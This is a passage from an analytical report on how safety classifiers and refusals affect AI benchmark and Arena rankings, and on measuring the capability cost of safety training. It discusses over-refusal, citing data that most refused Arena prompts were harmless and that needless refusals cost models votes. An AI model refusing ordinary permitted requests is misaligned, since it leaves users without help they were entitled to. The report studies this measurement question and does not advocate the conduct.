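On the three coding tests where Fable 5 scored at least 80% in Anthropic's June table, Opus 4.8 scored between 69% and 89%. Opus 4.8 scored only 13.4% on the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, another coding test, but Fable 5 also scored low there, at 29.3%. Opus 4.8 is therefore unlikely to do so badly on tasks where Fable 5 had scored well. The rerun more likely gave zeros to many blocked tasks, or used a different set of tasks. BridgeBench is decent evidence that the new classifier intervened often, but it doesn't reliably show how much worse the combined product had become.

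Mercor's rerun is more convincing because Fable 5 lost points on APEX-SWE but hardly any on APEX-Agents. A general decline in the model would probably have lowered both scores. Most of the loss also involved system logs, which a cybersecurity filter might mistake for an attack.

Even so, Fable 5 kept first place on APEX-SWE. The effect on a model's rank depends as much on how close its rivals' scores are as on how many points it loses. If a classifier had diverted every Terminal-Bench 2.1 trial to Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 had done as well as it does alone, Fable 5's June score would have fallen by only 1.6 points, but GPT-5.5 would have taken first place.

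When a benchmark is rerun at a later date, the agent software, the tasks or the company's servers may have changed, and an outside tester cannot inspect the weights to confirm that the model is the same. Testing both versions at the same time avoids this problem. For reruns, logs that name the model behind each answer help, because the tester can check whether the lost points came from tasks that a substitute model handled.

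### The September 2026 scores for version 5.1

Anthropic published another pair with version 5.1, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The new edition has 66 tasks and emphasizes subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics chip performance. Anthropic's September system card reports the number of trials and standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for every model. The last column below, calculated from the scores and trial counts, agrees with that range.

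| Model | Score | Trials | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 660 | 1.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 990 | 1.6 |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 990 | 1.6 |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 990 | 1.6 |

#### Testing the gap against chance

The safeguards appear to have lowered the model's score by 5.1 points. The standard error of that gap is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. Anthropic's range of 1.6 to 2 points for each score's standard error gives a combined error of 2.3 to 2.8 points, so the gap is 1.8 to 2.3 times the combined error. If the two versions were equally good and every trial were independent, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly 2% to 7% of such comparisons.

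paddo concludes from the standard errors that the gap is real. On the arithmetic alone that is a little too confident, although the calculation probably overstates the noise. It treats every trial as if it had the same chance of success. In practice an agent passes some tasks almost every time and fails others almost every time, and repeating those tasks produces little variation. Since both versions attempted the same 66 tasks, differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. The gap on these particular tasks is therefore more secure than the calculation suggests.

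It is much less certain that a different set of tasks would show a similar gap. A loss of 5.1 points on a 66-task test amounts to about 3.4 tasks. If the safeguards turned three or four tasks from certain passes into certain failures and did not affect the others, the standard error for a new sample of 66 tasks would be about 2.7 points. The gap could then plausibly be anywhere from zero to 10 points.

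Running more trials of the same tasks would not fix this. Anthropic makes the same point about Terminal-Bench-Science, a related test of 70 scientific tasks, where standard errors were 3.5 to 4.5 points despite 700 or more trials per model. Most of that uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test, because a given model solves two-thirds of them either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time.

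#### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic could see when the safeguards intervened, which is the better reason to believe that they caused the gap. In a footnote on its launch page, which paddo quotes, the company attributes the difference to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened".

The word "earlier" implies that the tested safeguards were older than the ones released with Fable 5.1. According to paddo, Anthropic says its newer cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. If all the interventions on Terminal-Bench were false alarms, and they fell by the same 60%, the gap would shrink to about 2 points and Fable 5.1 would score about 59%. The published 55.8% may therefore understate the performance customers got.

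The interventions may not all have been false alarms. paddo argues from Anthropic's description of the test that it contains no cybersecurity work, but the description names the subjects the test emphasizes and does not list all 66 tasks. Some tasks could involve security work, or ordinary work that uses the same techniques.

#### First place with weaker support

Fable 5.1 still ranked above Opus 5, but by 3.5 points, compared with 8.6 for Mythos 5.1. The Mythos 5.1 lead is about 3.5 combined standard errors, large enough to be confident that the underlying model beats Opus 5 on this test. The Fable 5.1 lead is about 1.6 combined standard errors, which is fairly weak evidence that the public product does too. Readers couldn't see this difference in a table that showed only ranks, because Anthropic's newest model comes first either way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was well behind at 37.3%, in a different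 coding tool.

The September card also reports version 5 scores on this test, 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5. A gap this small is hard to detect. The public leaderboard gave Fable 5 44.5% after five trials per task, so its two scores differ by 2.5 points, almost as much as the 3 points between the restricted Fable 5 and the unrestricted Mythos 5 on the card.

For a rough idea of how many trials a tester needs, let *p* be the average score and *g* the gap, both as fractions. If the trials are independent, the gap will equal two combined standard errors when each version has

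*n* = 8*p*(1 − *p*) / *g*²

trials. A 3-point gap near 44% requires about 2,200 trials of each version, or 33 per task. A tester with a limited budget could learn more by finding the tasks that trigger the classifiers and repeating only those with the safeguards on and off. The remaining tasks would contribute little except noise.

The gap was larger for version 5.1 than for version 5, although the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. The gap may grow when a developer improves its main model but keeps the old substitute, because the main model would have passed more of the diverted tasks. For example, if the classifiers always divert 10% of tasks and the substitute passes 30% of those, a model that would have passed 45% of them loses 1.5 points overall, and one that would have passed 61% loses 3.1. Fable 5.1 still sent cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though it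 sent biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

### Tables that mix the two versions

The software company Vellum notes that Mythos 5.1 appears in only one row of Anthropic's launch table, the one for Terminal-Bench 4.0. The September card reports many other results, but its tests handled interventions in different ways, and some comparisons are between a model with safeguards and one without.

On OSWorld 2.0, a newer and harder test of computer use, Anthropic scored Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks, ahead of Opus 5 at 39.6%. The zero-score rule could not have raised Fable 5.1's result, so it does not explain the lead.

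AutomationBench, which tests business workflows such as updating customer records, is harder to interpret. Fable 5 scored 17.05% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. paddo writes that both models received zeros for interventions on this test. According to the card, only Fable 5 did, and substitutes completed the work in all other cases. Part of the 14-point improvement may therefore come from a change in how Anthropic handled interventions, but estimating how much would require the number of interventions.

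On Toolathlon, a test of long office tasks that require many tools, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its classifiers and the comparison models without theirs. Fable 5.1 came fourth of five with 77.8%, behind Opus 5 (80.6%), Opus 4.8 (79.9%) and Mythos 5 (79.3%). The safeguards affected only 15 of Fable 5.1's 324 trials. A substitute model completed all or part of 11 of these, and the classifiers ended the other four, which Anthropic counted as failures.

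Those 15 trials make Fable 5.1's rank uncertain. It passed 252 trials. If it had also passed the four that the classifiers ended, its score would be 79.0%, still fourth. If, in addition, the substitute failed all 11 of its trials and Fable 5.1 would have passed them, its score would be 82.4% and it would rank first. The second case is unlikely, but running the same weights without safeguards could have ruled it out.

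How often a substitute appears also depends on whether the tester counts runs or turns. When Anthropic tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on ProgramBench, Opus 5 completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs, but fewer than 1% of all turns. The teams could have scored no more than 28% under a rule that fails any run involving a substitute, even though Fable 5.1 did nearly all the work. Anthropic advises using the teams' ProgramBench scores only to compare ways of organizing the agents.

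The September card's summary table can make this comparison confusing because it puts Fable and Mythos in one column and usually gives a single score for both. For Humanity's Last Exam without tools, the version 5 column shows 57.8%, while the June card reported 59.0% for Mythos 5. The safeguards might explain the difference, or Anthropic might have rerun the test under other conditions, so the 1.2-point difference is not a reliable measure of the safeguards' effect.

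The same care applies to version 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, and calls both Mythos unless the distinction matters. Using one name is convenient when discussing the weights but would be misleading in a leaderboard, because most customers can use only Fable, and a score measured on Mythos may include answers that Fable would refuse or pass to another model.

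## Measuring the penalty for refusals in human-vote rankings

To measure how much refusals hurt a model's ranking on Arena, researchers need to know how often it refuses, how often it wins when it refuses, and how often it would have won if it had answered. They can get the first two from Arena's votes but have to estimate the third, and most of the disagreement about refusal penalties is over how to estimate it.

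Much of the research uses votes that Arena has made public. The platform was originally called Chatbot Arena and has also been called LMArena, so studies of the same votes refer to it by different names.

### From votes to rating points

Arena's Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two models' strengths *s* into a probability of winning, becomes a subtraction when β stands for the natural logarithm of *s*:

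ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = β_A − β_B

where *P* is the probability that A wins. The left side is the log-odds of a win. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the fitting as a logistic regression. Each vote is a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others, and the software looks for the β values that best predict who won.

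Ratings of this kind usually appear on the scale that chess players know as Elo, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one:

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Between two evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side.

A model's published rating combines its performance when it answers and when it refuses, in proportion to how often it does each. Suppose a model is level with its rivals when it answers but wins only 12% of votes when it refuses. That win rate corresponds to a rating 346 points below its rivals'.

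Giving each model a single rating is an approximation, and it is least accurate for closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their battles, excluding ties, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the ratings predicted, or 1.19 times when ties were counted as Arena counts them. Bakshi and colleagues favor the explanation that voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ.

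A refusal could easily be one of those details. A developer that compares a stricter version of its model directly with a looser one may therefore see a more lopsided result than the two ratings suggest. The overall ranking is more reliable, since correcting for the effect hardly changed the leaderboard's order.

### How voters treated refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) provides the most detailed measurement. Pasch started with 57,477 battles and dropped the multi-turn conversations, because a user might have rephrased a request or tried to persuade the model to comply. That left 49,938 battles, each with one prompt and two responses.

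Pasch sorted responses by the kind of concern the model raised and by whether it still attempted the task. In an ethical refusal, the model cites safety, legality or appropriateness. In a technical refusal, it cites something it lacks, such as live data; this usually counts as an abstention in the narrower vocabulary. In a disclaimer, the model raises either kind of concern but still attempts the task.

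To find examples, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I cannot", found about 6,700 battles, and labelled 3,500 responses from them by hand. Pasch then used those labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort all the rest. The classifier was right on 88% of the labelled responses held back from training.

| Response | Number | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
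| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Ethical refusals won about a quarter as often as ordinary answers and half as often as technical refusals. Voters evidently minded a refusal less when the model said it was unable to do the task than when it declined on ethical grounds. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers.

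Responses with ethical disclaimers won 27% of the time against ordinary answers. Their overall win rate is higher than that of ordinary answers, in large part because a prompt that makes one model add a warning often makes the other refuse outright, and a refusal is easier to beat.

The classifier's mistakes probably matter less than its 12% error rate suggests. Pasch tested it on responses chosen because they were likely to contain refusals, while most Arena responses are ordinary answers. Ordinary answers win 36% of the time and the ethical refusal category won 8%, so even if genuine refusals never won, at most about 22% of the category could be misclassified answers that win at the usual rate. That is less than the third they would make up if the classifier mistook just 1% of ordinary answers, or about 870, for ethical refusals. Such errors would also make the penalty look smaller than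 it is.

#### Adjusting for the opponent and the wording

Pasch also ran regressions that controlled for the models, response length, how closely the response matched the prompt, and the type of opposing response. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21.

The adjusted penalty for ethical refusals is larger than the raw gap of 28 points. This is probably because two models given the same sensitive prompt often both refuse, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against an answer, which raises the raw win rate for refusals.

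Among ethical refusals, the win rate was 9 points higher for each standard deviation of extra length and 1.6 points higher for a closer match to the prompt's subject. Refusals that give a reason or offer an alternative tend to be longer than stock apologies, which may partly explain the length result, but longer text might also win for other reasons.

#### Sensitive and harmless prompts

To see whether voters forgave refusals of genuinely risky requests, Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence and illegal activity. It did not flag 70% of them. Many were jokes or questions about things like cheating in video games.

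Refusals won 11% of votes on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged prompts. On prompts about illicit activity, refusals won 15% of votes, lost 34% and tied 51%. If ties count as half wins, refusing an illicit request earned about 40% of the available credit, compared with 26% for refusing an unflagged one. Over-refusal therefore seems to hurt a model's results more than refusing illicit requests does, both because it was more common and because each case lost more credit.

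Pasch takes this as a sign that users accept a refusal when the reason for it is clear. The high share of ties suggests another possible explanation. Both models are more likely to refuse when a prompt asks for help with a crime, and a voter who gets two refusals has little reason to prefer either. Distinguishing between these explanations would require win rates for flagged prompts on which only one model refused.

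#### A model as the judge

Some leaderboards save money by having a language model choose the better response. The January 2025 version of Pasch's paper compared such judges with human voters and found that the judges penalized refusals notably less. Replacing voters with a model would probably rank cautious models higher, even if the judge's other choices matched the voters'.

### What a refusal rate costs in rank

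The following example is illustrative. A model is level with its rivals, so it wins half its votes when it answers, and it wins 12% when it refuses. If it refuses a share *r* of prompts, its overall win rate is

*w* = 0.5(1 − *r*) + 0.12*r*

and its rating changes by 400 log₁₀[*w* / (1 − *w*)]. Refusing 2% of prompts gives a win rate of 49.24% and costs about 5 points. Refusing 10% gives 46.2% and costs about 26.

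The assumed 12% is close to the 14% win rate of Pasch's ethical refusals, excluding ties. Arena counts ties, however, so the example needs checking against two other versions. One uses Pasch's raw results, in which a refusal gets 28.5% of the credit (8% wins plus half of 41% ties). The other uses the regression, in which a refusal lowers the expected credit by about 35 points (a 37.5-point fall in wins, offset by half the rise in ties). Pasch's table gives that rise as 0.5 points, but it should be 5.5 because the changes in wins, losses and ties must sum to zero.

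| Share of prompts refused | Example: 12% of votes | Pasch's raw results | Pasch's regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| 5% | 13 points | 7 points | 12 points |
| 10% | 26 points | 15 points | 24 points |

The raw results understate the penalty for refusals. The model's rivals refuse many of the same prompts, so it would often have beaten them by answering, and would have scored higher than the 50% assumed in the raw results. The regression accounts for this, and its estimate is close to the one in the simple example.

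#### Against the gaps on the leaderboard

These losses are large compared with the gaps between leading models. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology news site, gives Arena's overall ranking for 16–22 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1527, followed by two other Gemini 4 models at 1520 and 1513 and Meta's Muse Wonder at 1511. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, and the tenth-place model had 1501.

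Taking 5 points off Fable 5.2's rating would drop it to tenth at best. Taking off 26 would put it below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked 29th with a rating of 1482. Gemini 4 Carbon could lose 5 points and stay first, but losing 26 would tie it with the model in tenth place.

Refusals affect rankings through differences in refusal rates, since models that refuse equally often lose about the same amount. In Pasch's data, 2.7% of all responses were ethical refusals, so a model that refused 2% of the time would have refused slightly less often than average and might have gained from it.

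Small penalties are also hard to detect. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. For a model that wins about half of 1,000 decisive votes, the rating has a standard error of roughly 11 points, twice the rating loss from refusing 2% of prompts. A 5-point loss would equal two standard errors after about 17,000 votes, and a 26-point loss after about 700. IT之家 cautions that models whose scores differ by less than the margin of error should count as tied.

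### Do refusals cause the lost votes?

A response that refuses may lose a vote for reasons other than the refusal, because refusals aren't randomly assigned. The prompts that provoke them are unusual, the models that refuse most may differ in other ways, and a typical refusal is also short, plain and a little cold.

#### Users choose the prompts

People who ask an anonymous chatbot for something risky usually want to get it, so users who are refused on Arena are especially likely to mind. Pasch's penalty is therefore a fair description of what happens on Arena but a poor estimate of how the public feels about refusals. The penalty also depends on which volunteers vote on Arena, and the same model would lose more points if they tested its limits more often.

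Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, include users' choice of prompt in their analysis. They fit a discrete choice model to LMArena votes. This kind of model assumes that an option's value depends partly on measurable features and partly on chance, and researchers use people's choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Kireyev and Vitorino jointly estimate users' preferences for making risky prompts and their choice of the language model that offers the best response, given that it might refuse.

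As a simplified example, suppose a good answer from a strong model is worth 10 to a user, an answer from a weaker model is worth 6, and a refusal is worth 0. On safe prompts, which neither model refuses, the strong model is the better choice. If the strong model refuses half of all risky prompts and the weaker one refuses a tenth, their expected values on those prompts are 5 and 5.4, so the weaker model is the better choice there.

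Kireyev and Vitorino find that proprietary models in the LMArena data gave better responses than open-source ones but also refused more often. A simple comparison of win rates between strict and lenient models would therefore mix the effects of quality and strictness. A strict model can rank high because its answers are good enough to make up for its refusals. The study then uses users' preferences to examine competition between developers.

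Inferring which product people would choose from Arena votes requires some caution, because the votes only show which of two responses people liked. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so users cannot take a risky prompt to a model they know to be lenient. Any estimate of how much refusals would lead users to switch services therefore depends on the assumptions in the choice model.

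#### The answer the model never gave

Pasch's regression compares responses from the same models, which removes any general difference in quality between strict and lenient models. It can't show how good an answer would have been if the model hadn't refused. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which also fits a choice model to Arena votes, suggests that a model's average quality is a poor guide to this. Differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in the judged accuracy of responses, and the other 91% was among responses from the same model.

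The regression overstates the penalty for refusing if models tend to refuse prompts they would have answered badly, because answering those prompts would have won fewer votes than usual. It understates the penalty if models tend to refuse prompts they could have answered very well. The GPQA results for Fable 5 suggest neither pattern, since the unrestricted model apparently did as well on the refused questions as on the rest. But those were science questions with right answers, and most Arena prompts are not.

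#### Length and formatting

Arena's style control shows how much presentation can move a ranking. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the regression: the length of the response and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The model becomes

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = β_A − β_B + γ·*z*

where *z* holds the differences in style between the two responses and γ holds the effect of each. The β values then estimate how strong the models would be if their responses were alike in style.

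GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. Response length had by far the largest effect.

Correcting for style alone raised Claude's ranking, but refusals may still have contributed to its earlier position, because refusals are short and the correction adjusts for length. Li and colleagues measure the length difference as a share of the two responses' combined length, so a 20-token refusal against a 500-token answer scores −0.92, close to the minimum of −1. The regression therefore attributes part of the loss to length and lowers the model's own rating less, so some of Claude's rise may have been compensation for refusing.

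The same method could isolate the effect of refusals. Li and colleagues mention refusal-related words as a possible feature, though they did not include it among their four. If the method included a marker for whether each response is a refusal, the marker's coefficient would estimate the refusal penalty, and β would estimate the model's strength when it answers. In the illustrative example, the coefficient would be about −2, the log-odds of a 12% win rate. A leaderboard could publish ratings with and without this correction, much as Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5. Like the answered-only score, the corrected rating would have the weakness of leaving out the prompts a model refused.

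#### Tone

A refusal can also sound dismissive. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to sentiment and emoji in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). They had a Gemini model rate each response from very negative to very positive, and they counted the emoji. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Responses with a negative tone, defined in the instructions as slightly dismissive or mildly critical, won 36% of battles against neutral ones, 29% against positive ones and 22% against very positive ones. Ethical refusals won about 14% of their decisive votes in Pasch's data, a lower rate than in any of these pairings. The comparison is rough because the two datasets differ and some of the negative responses were probably refusals. Still, an unfriendly tone alone seems too weak to explain the whole penalty.

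Very negative responses beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where users reward a model that plays along and mark down one that deflects. If so, the result partly reflects users' preference for getting what they asked for, rather than a preference about tone.

#### Evidence from experiments

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides which response a person sees. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. The style of the response largely determined how people felt about it, while their actual reason for asking made almost no difference. Giving general information without actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

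That supports a causal effect and is consistent with disclaimers doing better on Arena. It doesn't give a rating penalty, because how people perceive a response doesn't establish which of two anonymous responses they would vote for.

The refusal penalty could be measured with restricted and unrestricted versions of a model that share the same weights. A tester would collect harmless Arena prompts that the restricted version had refused, get answers to them from the unrestricted version, and randomly show voters either the refusal or the answer beside the same rival response. The difference in win rate would be the refusal penalty for those prompts, since the prompt, the opponent and the model's weights would stay the same. Much of what this test requires already exists. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* collected missing responses to recorded Arena prompts from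 a set of ten models, and Arena lets developers test several variants before release.

### How Arena treated refusals and fallback in 2026

Before calculating ratings, Arena uses published filters to remove votes involving over-repeated prompts, attempts to make a model reveal its identity, and users with anomalous voting patterns. Since September 2025 it has also removed image requests that users mistakenly sent to the text board. A text model can only decline such requests, so this filter already keeps one kind of technical refusal from affecting models' ratings.

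Neither the policy page nor Arena's changelog up to late October 2026 contains a similar rule for safety refusals. The changelog doesn't mention fallback either. So by default, a refusal that a voter sees is treated like any other response.

This matters a good deal for models with safeguard classifiers. When a classifier blocks a prompt, Arena could show the voter an empty response or a message, discard the battle, or pass the prompt to a substitute model. Each option would produce a different rating.

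Suppose, for illustration, that classifiers blocked 5% of Fable 5's Arena prompts. If voters saw refusals to those prompts and preferred them 12% of the time, Fable 5 would lose about 13 points. If a substitute model rated 30 points lower answered those prompts instead, Fable 5 would lose only about 1.5 points. In September, Arena listed Fable 5 at 1506 on the text board, one point ahead of Anthropic's older Opus 4.6. Refusals could have narrowed a larger lead, or voters may have liked the two models equally well. The rating alone is not enough to tell which.

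Fable 5's text rating is even harder to interpret because it may combine votes from before and after the change of classifier. Arena limited the model's scores to votes from July onward on some boards, but not on the text board.

Two other changes affect how heavily refusals count. In May 2026 Arena began including votes from ordinary one-to-one chats that it had converted into battles. These prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding, and Arena uses only the votes that pick a winner. In Pasch's data, 41% of ethical refusals ended in ties, which reduced their penalty, but ties don't count in the converted battles. The search board has defaulted to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model since August 2025, after Arena found that style had a different effect there. Ratings there are therefore not corrected for length by default, so they reflect the full penalty for a short refusal.

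Arena adds corrections when it finds a bias. For the converted chats, it corrected for voters' tendency to favor the response on the left and for the advantage of models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to. It could add a term for refusals to the same regression.

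## Measuring what safety training does to capabilities

Measuring the alignment tax takes different experiments from the comparison of Fable 5 with Mythos 5. When the training is specifically about safety, researchers also call the loss a safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

tax = max(0, *J*_before − *J*_after)

where *J* is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and programming. A model that scores the same or better after safety training has paid no tax.

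Other definitions assume that safety training reduces capabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". The formula does not assume a loss, but it is flawed because it counts losses and ignores gains. A tester who applies it separately to many noisy benchmarks and averages the results will find a tax even if the training changed nothing. Reporting the difference in scores, whether positive or negative, avoids this.

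### How safety training could weaken a model

The most general explanation is forgetting. Safety training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so it can disturb unrelated skills. Sun and colleagues describe this with gradients, the directions in which a small change to the weights would most improve the model at a given task. If *g*_s is the gradient for safety, *g*_r the gradient for reasoning and η the size of the training step, one step of safety training changes the reasoning score by roughly

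η⟨*g*_s, *g*_r⟩.

The bracketed term is positive when the two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict. Safety training therefore lowers reasoning ability only to the extent that the two directions conflict, and how much they conflict depends on the model and the training examples.

Safety training may also shorten a model's reasoning. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, while many safety examples pair a harmful request with a sentence or two of thought and a refusal. A model trained on these examples may start to write less working on algebra problems too.

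Developers can also remove knowledge deliberately by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but this risks removing related knowledge too. For example, a model trained without texts on malware may be worse at defending a network.

Finally, the model may start to refuse harmless questions that it can still answer. Comparing scores before and after training doesn't separate these refusals from lost ability unless the tester counts them. If the trained model refuses 1% of the questions, refusals can explain at most 1 percentage point of the drop in its score.

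### What each comparison can show

| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One model before and after safety training | The total change in score from that training | Whether the safety content caused the change, or any further training would have |
| One model before and after someone reduces its refusals | How far refusals were holding down the score | Ability that the model lost during safety training |
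| Safety and capability scores across many models | Whether the two tend to rise and fall together | Why they do |

Testing a model before and after safety training comes closest to an experiment, but it needs a control because almost any further training can weaken skills the model already has. The best control is a copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on harmless examples of similar length and style. Most of the studies below lack one, so they measure the capability lost to a particular training recipe better than the capability lost to safety itself.

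Researchers can reduce refusals in a finished open-weight model without needing the developer's earlier versions. If the scores barely change, refusals were not lowering them much. But a skill that the model forgot during safety training does not return when it stops refusing, so the alignment tax could be large even if the score is unchanged. A lower score is also ambiguous, because the intervention may have damaged the model.

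### Findings from 2021 to 2024

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of the alignment tax to Askell and colleagues in 2021. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper made the term widely known the following year. OpenAI had used human ratings to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the model got worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Mixing in text of the kind used in GPT-3's original training greatly reduced the losses, which suggests that forgetting was a major cause. The training aimed at helpfulness as well as safety, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of teaching a model to refuse.

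In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested open chat models before and after reducing their refusals. Scores for general knowledge, science and school mathematics mostly changed very little, but scores fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Refusals had evidently not been lowering scores much on the ordinary tests, which is unsurprising because few of their questions would make a chat model refuse. The comparison does not show how much ability the models had lost in safety training.

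### Recent experiments on chat models

#### Staged preference training

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, in versions without their built-in guardrails. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of safe and unsafe responses and makes the safe one more likely. Standard DPO takes the pairs in random order. Their staged version sorts the pairs from easy to hard and trains in three rounds, each starting from the model produced by the previous one.

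Across three sets of harmful requests, staged training cut the average rate of harmful responses from 23.5% to 9.9%. The table shows each model's change relative to standard DPO, in percentage points. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | −2.0 | −3.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.9 | +0.9 | −24.8 |
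| Yi-1.5-9B | −3.0 | +0.2 | −7.7 |

The losses on MMLU are small but probably real, since Kumar and colleagues trained each version three times and the results varied much less between runs than between versions. Both versions had been through safety training, so the comparison measures only the additional loss from the staged method, not the full alignment tax. Before safety training, the models gave harmful responses to 73–94% of the requests. Standard DPO eliminated most of those responses, and the table doesn't show any capability lost in the process.

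Among the three models, larger safety gains came with smaller losses on MMLU. Qwen3-8B had by far the largest safety gain and the smallest loss, while Yi-1.5-9B had the smallest gain and the largest loss. Needless refusals probably don't explain the losses, because all three models still refused almost no harmless requests. Too much training is a more likely cause. Kumar and colleagues found that the full number of passes through the data slightly degraded Yi-1.5-9B's quality, so they gave it fewer passes than the other models.

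#### More supportive refusals

*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) aimed to improve refusals rather than add more of them. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 7,019 requests about suicide, drugs, violence and similar subjects, each paired with a refusal that offers sympathy, a practical step and a source of help.

The model's MMLU score fell 4.2 points, from 84.4% to 80.2%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the drop is far too large to be chance. The paper's text reports a 3-point gain on HellaSwag, but its table shows a gain of 0.3 points, from 63.8% to 64.1%, which is well within the margin of error.

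The narrow training data may have caused the loss on MMLU. All the training responses came from 14 handwritten templates, and the trained model sometimes treated factual questions as personal crises. Refusals probably did not cause the loss. The testing software that Barmina and colleagues used normally compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so the model cannot refuse.

The same study shows why a lower score doesn't prove that a model has lost ability. Barmina and colleagues also asked for supportive refusals in the system prompt, without any training. These instructions lowered the HellaSwag score to 57.1%, from 62.1% with a one-line prompt. The weights had not changed, so the model still had the ability. A tester who saw only the two scores might have reported the 5-point drop as an alignment tax.

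#### Reasons without the refusal phrase

A typical refusal is a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by an explanation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what each part teaches a model. They trained four open models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. Some copies learned from the stock phrase alone, some from the explanation alone and some from both.

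Dropping the phrase and keeping only the reasons made the models much less likely to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and it hardly changed their average scores on six capability tests. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 54.1% with both parts and 53.3% with reasons alone. Mistral-7B averaged 47.1% with both parts and 47.7% with reasons alone.

Some MMLU scores changed a lot, though Kim and Kim call the differences in average scores negligible. Training on reasons alone lowered Llama's MMLU score by 5.8 points and raised Mistral's by 4.3. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so luck with the questions cannot explain changes of that size. The trained models answered differently, perhaps because of chance variation between training runs or because their answers were harder for the exact-match grader to parse. Since the effects go in opposite directions, they are little help in predicting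 how a third model's score would change.

The experiment is good evidence that a developer can reduce needless refusals without consistently lowering the model's capabilities. It can't measure the alignment tax, because every copy in the capability comparison had some safety training.

### Reasoning models and the safety tax

The largest reported losses are in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an existing open model trained to reason at length, and updated all its weights over five passes through 1,000 safety examples. They trained one version on DirectRefusal, which contains immediate refusals with a short, fixed piece of reasoning, and another on SafeChain, which contains long reasoning before each response.

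| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
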